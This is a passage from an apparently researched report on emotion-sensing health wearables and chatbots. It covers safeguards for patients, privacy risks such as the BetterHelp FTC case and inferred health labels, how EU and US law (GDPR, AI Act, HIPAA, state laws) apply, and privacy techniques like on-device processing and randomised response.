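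These answers are weak evidence about patients. Three-quarters of the respondents were healthy young or middle-aged adults, only 20 were in rehabilitation, and just 8 gave their age as over 60. Half finished the questionnaire in under four minutes. It is easy to say you would try an imaginary device, and a 30-year-old picturing old age may want different things from an 80-year-old woman with a camera in her sitting room. The German interviewees were much closer to that situation and much more doubtful, but there were only 27 of them and they were also judging imaginary devices. Attitudes may also differ between countries. In the United States, a survey reported in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* found public discomfort with emotion AI.

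### Would safeguards help?

**Letting the patient set the goal** answers much of the objection to emotional norms. If the widower wants to sleep better but not to grieve less, the programme should work on sleep. But a menu that offers only "feel calmer" and "be more active" leaves patients little choice, so they need to be able to write in their own goal or choose none. Patients who choose a goal also don't accept every means of reaching it, so Martin's wish to keep his sight doesn't permit anyone to frighten him into testing.

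**The patient sees and corrects the reading.** Correction matters most when it changes what happens next, as in the ring-based chatbot whose instructions give the user's account priority over the sensor reading. Patients who see the reading first may defer to it instead of correcting it. A programme could ask "How are you feeling?", record the answer, and only then show the reading to patients who want to see it. It would also have to accept a refusal to answer as a correction.

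**The patient can switch off the sensing without losing care.** Of the four safeguards, this one does the most for people who depend on others, and it is the most expensive. If Martin turns off the sensing, he should keep his glucose meter, his reminders and his nurse's calls. A clinic that has replaced the calls with sensors will have no calls to offer him. The clinic also has to decide in advance how to respond when the data stop. If worried staff call every time, patients will leave the sensor on to avoid the fuss. They might accept one call, as long as it settles the matter.

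**A clinician stays responsible.** The public seems to care about this. Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026), in *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, found that confidence in the clinician's ability was the strongest predictor of whether people considered automated decisions fair. That confidence could also lead patients to accept software that their clinician has never examined. A nurse with dozens of patients can't approve every message, but she can reasonably be responsible for the list of messages, the rules on when to send them, and answering patients who ask why they received one. Her judgement needs a check too, because clinicians may also prefer a calm patient to an angry one with a valid complaint.

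People with advanced dementia may be unable to set a goal, correct a reading or turn the device off. The clinician is then responsible for these decisions, with only the person's earlier statements and current reactions as a guide. For these patients, the device should probably sense very few states. Pain is the best candidate, because it usually calls for help whatever the person's values are, and someone who can no longer describe it may go untreated. Yi's respondents also wanted a device to respond to pain more often than to any other state. Anger is a poor candidate for automatic calming, because a resident who has lost most of her words may have no other way to object.

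## Who else can learn how a patient feels, and what does the law allow?

Martin has agreed to let his nurse know when he is frightened. The maker of his watch may also find out if its servers calculate the stress score, and so may any advertising company whose code runs inside the app, even though he gave his consent only to the clinic.

How well the law protects a patient depends on where he lives and who holds his pulse readings. The European Union (EU) regulates almost any use of his pulse to infer a feeling, though the heaviest duties don't apply until December 2027. In the United States, strict rules can cover a reading in a hospital's records, but hardly any cover the same reading on the watch company's servers. The EU's emotion rules don't cover typed words, which probably reveal more about a patient's feelings than his pulse does.

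### A fact that nobody recorded

People usually know which private facts they have shared, such as a diagnosis or a bank balance, but they may not know which emotions software has inferred. Software inferred from Martin's pulse readings that he is frightened at seven in the morning, which he never told anyone. He can't choose to withhold this inference, he can't correct it if he doesn't know it exists, and deleting his pulse readings would not remove it.

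Software can also draw such conclusions by combining facts that most people would share without a thought. Suppose that 10% of an app's users have an anxiety disorder, and that three habits are each twice as common among them as among other users: being awake at three in the morning, going out less and opening the health app many times a day. A user with one of these habits has an 18% chance of having the disorder. If the habits are otherwise unrelated, a user with all three has a 47% chance, and a user with five such habits has a 78% chance.

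At 47%, the software would still be wrong about more than half of the people it flagged. These errors would not protect those people, because a company that treats the label as true can act on it without showing it to them.

Inaccurate detectors can still threaten patients' privacy, because they are better at identifying who is usually anxious than when a person is anxious. An insurer would find it more useful to know that a patient is usually anxious than to know when.

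The label can also cause trouble inside the clinic. In *When healthcare AI infers distress, providers need rules*, Noimann-Zander (2026) points out that a dashboard can merge a measurement, such as heart rate, with an inference, such as "anxious". Noimann-Zander, who founded a company called X-Technology, wants records to separate what the sensor measured, what the model concluded and what a clinician made of it. For Martin, these might be a pulse of 93 while sitting, "80% likely to be stressed", and the nurse's note that he was upset about a high glucose reading and has no anxiety disorder. If the record keeps only the word "anxious", the next doctor may take it for a diagnosis. The UK's data protection regulator similarly advises marking inferences as inferences and recording where they came from.

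### From the wrist to the advertiser

A watch usually sends its readings to the phone, which sends them to the maker's servers. Many apps also contain code from advertising or analytics companies that can send information about the user directly to those companies. Apps and websites can also upload customer lists to advertisers, and the best-documented case of this in mental health did not involve a sensor.

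BetterHelp, a US company that sells online counselling, gave new customers a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had experienced depression or suicidal thoughts and whether they took any medication. The company promised several times during sign-up to use their health data only for limited purposes, such as providing counselling. In March 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused it of passing email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising.

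BetterHelp gave Facebook its customers' email addresses and disclosed that they had been in therapy before, so that Facebook could find similar people and show them advertisements. This made an ordinary email address sensitive, because it now identified someone who had been in therapy. According to the complaint, the advertising brought in tens of thousands of paying customers and millions of dollars. BetterHelp also put no limits on what the recipients did with the information, so Facebook could use it for its own research and product development.

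The FTC's final order made BetterHelp pay $7.8 million in partial refunds and banned it from sharing health data for advertising. The company must also get explicit consent before passing personal information to certain third parties, tell recipients to delete the data they received, and limit how long it keeps data. According to Fortune (2023), BetterHelp said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing. No court ruled on the accusations. The refunds went to people who had paid for the service between August 2017 and December 2020, so some waited years for a remedy. Deleting the data cannot undo any advertising it had already helped to target.

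The case complicates the argument for asking patients how they feel. Asking is more accurate than using a wristband, but that accuracy also makes the answers more valuable to advertisers and more damaging if they leak. Unlike a month of pulse readings, a statement such as "I have thought about suicide" needs no interpretation.

Insurers can get this information more openly, by asking customers for it. Since 2015, the US life insurer John Hancock has rewarded customers who share exercise data from a fitness tracker, and in 2018 it extended the scheme to all its life policies. The scheme covers exercise, not feelings, but the same trackers often produce a stress score. US law stops most health insurers from charging people more because they are ill, but life and disability insurers may generally take health into account.

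Employers can get the data through wellness programmes that give staff a free watch. They often receive only group averages, but in a small team an average may still reveal one person's score. Suppose five colleagues have an average stress score of 40, and the average rises to 45 when Martin joins. If the others' scores stay the same, his must be 70, because the six scores total 270 and the other five total 200.

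### What companies have tried to patent

Patent filings hint at what companies might do next. 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* describes a wearable that would record its user's voice and surroundings all day. Software would transcribe the speech, and a model would estimate the user's emotional state from the words and other cues. Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, says the purpose is to give better workout suggestions.

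The filing covers much more than exercise. According to *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings* (Toohey, 2026), the device would use cues such as sighs and laughter, and would log the user's location, nearby objects and when they take medicine. It could then connect these and report, for example, that someone tends to be happier at the time they take their medication (The Next Web, 2026).

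Some patients would want that report. It could show a woman that her mood drops two hours after each dose of a new tablet, a pattern she might never have noticed herself and could usefully tell her doctor about. But the device would combine data on mood, medicines, places and conversations in one company's hands, including conversations with people who never agreed to wear it.

The filing may never lead to a product. eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions* reports that the application was filed on 16 December 2025 and published on 2 July 2026, and that Meta says filings are not evidence of a coming product. Headlines called it a patent, but publication is a routine step for an application and doesn't mean that the patent office has granted it. Amazon did sell a similar device, the Halo wristband, which launched in 2020 and analysed the wearer's tone of voice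 through a built-in microphone. After a public backlash, Amazon left the microphone out of the 2021 model, and it dropped the product line in 2023.

The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) mentions workplace filings by other companies: Microsoft's on recording body language and expressions in meetings, Amazon's on tracking emotions by voice, and Nvidia's on inferring emotions from audio.

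*Patent Applications as Glimpses into the Sociotechnical Imaginary* (Karizat, Vinson and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic study of such patent applications in mental health. It covers 58 US applications for technology that monitors or detects emotions or mental health conditions. The inventors aimed to address inaccurate data, gaps in care, poor communication between patients and clinicians, difficulty regulating emotions, and harm that they attributed to mental illness.

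Patients would probably recognise the first four. The last worries Karizat and colleagues most, because they found applications that link mental illness with crime and portray patients as unpredictable and unable to act for themselves. Once an inventor describes patients this way, constant surveillance seems reasonable, and it becomes easier to ignore causes such as unaffordable care. The team calls its method ethical speculation and does not claim to predict what companies will build. US patent law does not require applicants to prove that an invention works, so the applications are better evidence of what inventors want than of what they can do. They are still relevant to the accuracy problem, because an inventor who thinks patients' own accounts are unreliable has a reason to trust the sensor over the patient.

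### Europe: health data and biometric data

The two most relevant European laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers all kinds of personal data, and the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose.

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data, including data about health, sex life, religion and political opinions, and biometric data used to identify a person. Organisations may not process these data unless an exception applies. The two most relevant exceptions are the person's explicit consent and the provision of health care by people bound to professional secrecy. A hospital can therefore use Martin's readings to treat him without asking for his consent to process them, but a watchmaker usually needs his explicit consent.

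Emotions are not among the categories of data that get extra protection under the GDPR, so an inferred emotion gets that protection only if it reveals something in one of those categories, usually health. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the categories broadly. In 2022 it held that data can be sensitive when they reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, and in 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data. A record that someone was anxious every morning for a month would therefore very likely count as health data, but a record that they were bored at three o'clock might well not, and then only the GDPR's ordinary rules would apply.

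Those ordinary rules can still be enough to stop emotion analysis. In the 2022 Budapest Bank case, the Hungarian data protection authority ordered the bank to stop using software to analyse the emotions of customers and employees in recorded calls. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, not special category data, and still found that the bank had broken several of the GDPR's main principles.

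The AI Act, by contrast, defines an *emotion recognition system* as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Under this law, biometric data include any personal data that come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, even if the data cannot identify anyone. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, count heartbeats, gait, voice, facial expressions and typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the content of written text.

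The definition of an emotion recognition system leaves out physical states such as pain and fatigue. A camera that detects pain in a woman with dementia is therefore not an emotion recognition system, while one that detects her distress is, although her face can look much the same in both states. Stress is harder to classify. A company might argue that its stress score describes the physical state of the heart, but that argument seems unlikely to succeed because the Commission's guidelines treat monitoring stress levels at work as emotion recognition.

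### Where the AI Act bans, and where it only regulates

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned software that infers people's emotions at work and in education. The ban covers job applicants as well as staff. One reason for it is the imbalance of power, which makes it hard for an employee to refuse. The Act also cites the limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability of emotion recognition, which match the three weaknesses found earlier in faces and bodily signals. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines leads back to the review of facial expressions by Barrett and colleagues.

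The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission interprets narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a medical device with a CE mark, the label that shows a product meets EU requirements. Detecting burnout or depression among staff does not qualify, and neither does assessing their well-being or motivation, even if the employer means well. A bus company could use a camera to detect when Martin is getting drowsy at the wheel, because fatigue is a physical state, but not to detect when he is irritable.

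The guidelines also forbid tracking employees while monitoring customers. This matters for hospitals because a ward is a workplace, and a camera that infers patients' distress will also film the nurses. If it infers the nurses' emotions too, the hospital could be breaking the ban. A wristband avoids this problem because it monitors only the patient.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but "high-risk". Its makers will have to manage risks, test accuracy, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. In one example, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a smartwatch that infers moods from voice or heart rate and suggests how to feel better as high-risk, even if only the wearer sees the result. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, this example was likely to cause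 debate in the wearables industry. The guidelines were still a draft in May 2026 and do not bind the courts.

An organisation that uses emotion recognition on people must also tell them so clearly, at the latest when they are first exposed to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the AI Act does not require this notice to give the reason for the monitoring, although the GDPR does require organisations to tell people why they process their data. A sign reading "This room uses emotion recognition" could satisfy the AI Act without telling a patient who receives the results.

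The EU amended the timetable through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The table combines the original dates, from the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, with those in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026.

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
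|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition, and that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay matters for patients because the Act's high-risk duties are the ones that cover accuracy. Until December 2027, a company can sell an emotion-sensing watch in the EU without meeting any of them. The Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design.

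### The United States: who holds the data?

The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its privacy rules bind health-care providers that bill electronically, health insurers, the clearing houses that process claims, and contractors that handle patients' data for any of these. They do not bind a company merely because it holds health data. If Martin lived in Ohio and bought his watch in a shop, HIPAA would not apply to the watchmaker. If he sent his stress score from the watch to his hospital, HIPAA would protect the hospital's copy but not the watchmaker's.

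HIPAA also lets providers share records for treatment, payment and their own operations without asking the patient each time. The law gives extra protection to a therapist's private notes on counselling sessions, if the therapist keeps them apart from the rest of the record. A detector's log of a patient's emotions would not normally qualify, because it isn't a therapist's notes on a conversation. So a therapist's private note that Martin is frightened can have stronger protection than a sensor's estimate that he is.

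For companies outside HIPAA, the FTC is the main federal enforcer, as in the BetterHelp case. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and a separate rule requires many health apps to notify users after disclosing their health records without permission. Enforcement works best when a company breaks a promise, and is much harder when its privacy policy openly reserves the right to share stress scores.

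Washington State's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, goes further. It covers consumer health data that HIPAA does not, explicitly including health information that a company derives from other data, by algorithm or otherwise. This rule best fits the example of the three habits. If a company uses shopping or phone data to conclude that someone has an anxiety disorder, that conclusion counts as health data even though the original data did not. Companies need consent to collect health data beyond what the requested service requires, separate consent to share them, and a signed authorisation to sell them. Residents can have their data deleted and can sue. However, the Act does not protect people in their role as employees, so workers cannot use it against their employers.

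The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates safety and effectiveness, not privacy, and how it treats a product depends mainly on what the maker claims. A product that helps people relax or manage stress can be a general wellness product, which the FDA does not review if the risk is low. A product that claims to diagnose or treat an anxiety disorder is a medical device. Since the FDA revised its wellness guidance in January 2026, wearables can estimate measures such as blood pressure or heart rate variability (HRV) as wellness products, as long as the figures are used only for wellness and not to guide medical treatment. The FDA therefore doesn't check whether a wellness product's stress score matches how stressed people feel, and the research with Garmin watches suggests that it often doesn't.

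Of these rules, only the one in Illinois explicitly mentions emotion detection in therapy. The state's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids companies to offer therapy by AI. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and, under conditions, for keeping notes, but not to communicate therapeutically with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own, or detect emotions or mental states. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The ban on detection applies regardless of the kind of data, so it seems to cover text as well as faces and pulses. The Act covers psychologists, social workers and counsellors but not physicians, and it exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

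The Illinois rule protects clients from a wrong label in a setting where it could do a lot of damage. It also prohibits uses that seem fairly harmless, such as software that tells a psychologist that her client's voice has become flatter over six sessions, even if she and the client both want it. The evidence on accuracy partly supports a cautious rule, but a ban excludes detectors that work along with those that don't.

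### Three products under the same rules

The table applies these laws to three products that Martin might use.

| | Hospital's anxiety monitor | Consumer watch's stress score | Text-only chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health data under the GDPR? | Yes | Very probably | When the messages reveal something about health |
| Emotion recognition under the AI Act? | Yes | Yes, if the Commission's draft stands | No |
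| Covered by HIPAA? | Yes | No | Only if a clinic or insurer provides it |
| FDA review? | Likely, if it claims to detect or help treat a disorder | No, if sold only for wellness | No, unless it claims to diagnose or treat |
| Illinois therapy law? | Stops therapists using it to detect emotions | Applies only if a therapist uses it that way | Bans it from offering therapy |

Readings from the hospital's monitor have the most protection. In Europe the hospital must tell Martin about the monitor, and in both Europe and the US it needs a lawful reason to share the reading. The rules do not settle how long a mistaken label lasts. Martin can ask a US hospital to correct "anxious" in his record, but it may refuse if it considers the entry accurate and complete. The GDPR gives him a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but that right is easier to use for a wrong birth date than for an opinion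 about his state of mind. If the record kept the sensor reading separate from the nurse's judgement, he could at least show what was wrong.

For the watch, the Act may not require anyone to inform Martin, even though European regulators regard the inference as intrusive enough to be high-risk. The duty to inform falls on the organisation that uses the system, and people who use a product for themselves do not count as such organisations. Martin seems to be the user, since he chose the watch and decides when to wear it. The maker might share the responsibility if it runs the detector on its own servers and decides how to use the results, but the guidelines do not settle this case. The GDPR still requires the maker to inform him, probably in a policy that few people read. In most of the United States he also depends on that policy, and nothing there requires the score to be correct.

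The AI Act regulates the chatbot most lightly, although people may tell it the most. Its maker must design it so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. If Martin types "I can't face the number" and the software concludes that he is afraid, the Act does not treat this as emotion recognition, because the conclusion rests on his words. If the software also based that conclusion on his unusually slow typing, it would become high-risk. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, AI companions could similarly fall under the rules if they read emotions from a voice or video call.

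There is a reasonable case for regulating words less strictly than bodily signals. People choose their words, whereas a pulse or a trembling voice can reveal a feeling they are trying to hide. Words are also so common online that a rule covering them would reach a great deal of ordinary software, including tools that sort customer complaints. But patients don't choose what software infers from their words. A woman who writes to a chatbot every night about recipes, her sister and not sleeping may have no idea that the messages together suggest depression. Judging by the evidence on accuracy, what patients write is also probably a better guide to their worries than their heart rate is, so the strictest rules apply to the weaker signal.

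The GDPR protects chatbot messages that reveal something about health. The European Commission's *AI Act* also lists two bans that apply whatever kind of data a system uses, one on harmful manipulation and one on harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. Neither ban stops a company from inferring how a user feels and keeping that inference. In the United States, a chatbot that avoids the word "therapy" may escape the Illinois ban, and outside states such as Washington its users rely mostly on the FTC for protection.

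### Keeping the reading on the watch

Engineers can prevent some of these problems by keeping the data on the patient's devices. With *on-device processing*, the watch or phone runs the detector itself instead of sending the signals to a server. This is practical but slow, as Mun and colleagues found when they tested such an agent.

On-device processing keeps a patient's feelings private only if the conclusions stay on the device along with the raw data. A pulse sensor that takes 25 readings a second collects about 2.2 million a day, while a detector that classifies the wearer's emotional state every ten minutes produces 144 results. A company that keeps the readings on the watch and uploads the results can truthfully advertise on-device processing. But an insurer would have little use for the raw readings and would be very interested to learn that a patient was classified as "stressed" 40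 times a day.

The messages can also reveal how a patient feels. If a server sends Martin the text written for mornings when he is frightened, whoever runs the server can tell that he is frightened. The phone can avoid this by storing the whole list of messages and choosing one itself. His wife or a colleague at the next desk can still find out from a message on his lock screen.

If no data leaves the phone, the maker has no readings to sell, leak or hand over to a court, and much of data protection law has little to apply to. The Commission's draft guidelines would still class the watch as high-risk, since they treat the inference itself as intrusive, whoever sees it. That seems right, because a wrong score can mislead the wearer even if nobody else sees it. Local processing also doesn't stop a controlling partner who knows the phone's passcode from seeing the readings.

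Makers need some data to test whether their detectors work, and a technique called randomised response lets them learn about a group without learning much about any member. Suppose 1,000 patients use an app and 300 of them are anxious today. Each phone simulates a coin toss. On heads it reports the truth, and on tails it reports "yes" or "no" at random. The maker can expect about 400 reports of "yes", 250 of them from random answers. It subtracts the 250, doubles the remaining 150, and gets the correct total of 300. But if Martin's phone reports "yes", the chance that he is anxious is only 56%, compared with 30% for a patient picked at random. Randomised response is a simple form of *differential privacy*. Repeated reports weaken the privacy protection, because a phone that reports "yes" on 70 days out of 100 probably belongs to somebody who is usually anxious.

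Removing names is a weaker safeguard, because a few ordinary facts can single out one patient among a couple of hundred. The models trained on patients in Berlin may have done this, and a year of locations or heartbeats is far more distinctive than a few such facts. Encryption is essential against thieves, but a company that holds the key can still read and share the data. It would not have protected BetterHelp's customers, because the company itself passed their data on.

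None of these methods can fully protect a reading that is meant to reach a nurse. She can't help Martin with a fear that never leaves his phone, and a deliberately blurred answer would be useless to her. But the phone can send less. Instead of sending a daily chart of his stress, it could ask him in the evening whether he wants to tell her that high readings frighten him, and send that one sentence if he agrees. His clinic would then hold a fact he had chosen to disclose, and no server would hold a stress chart that anyone else could ask for.
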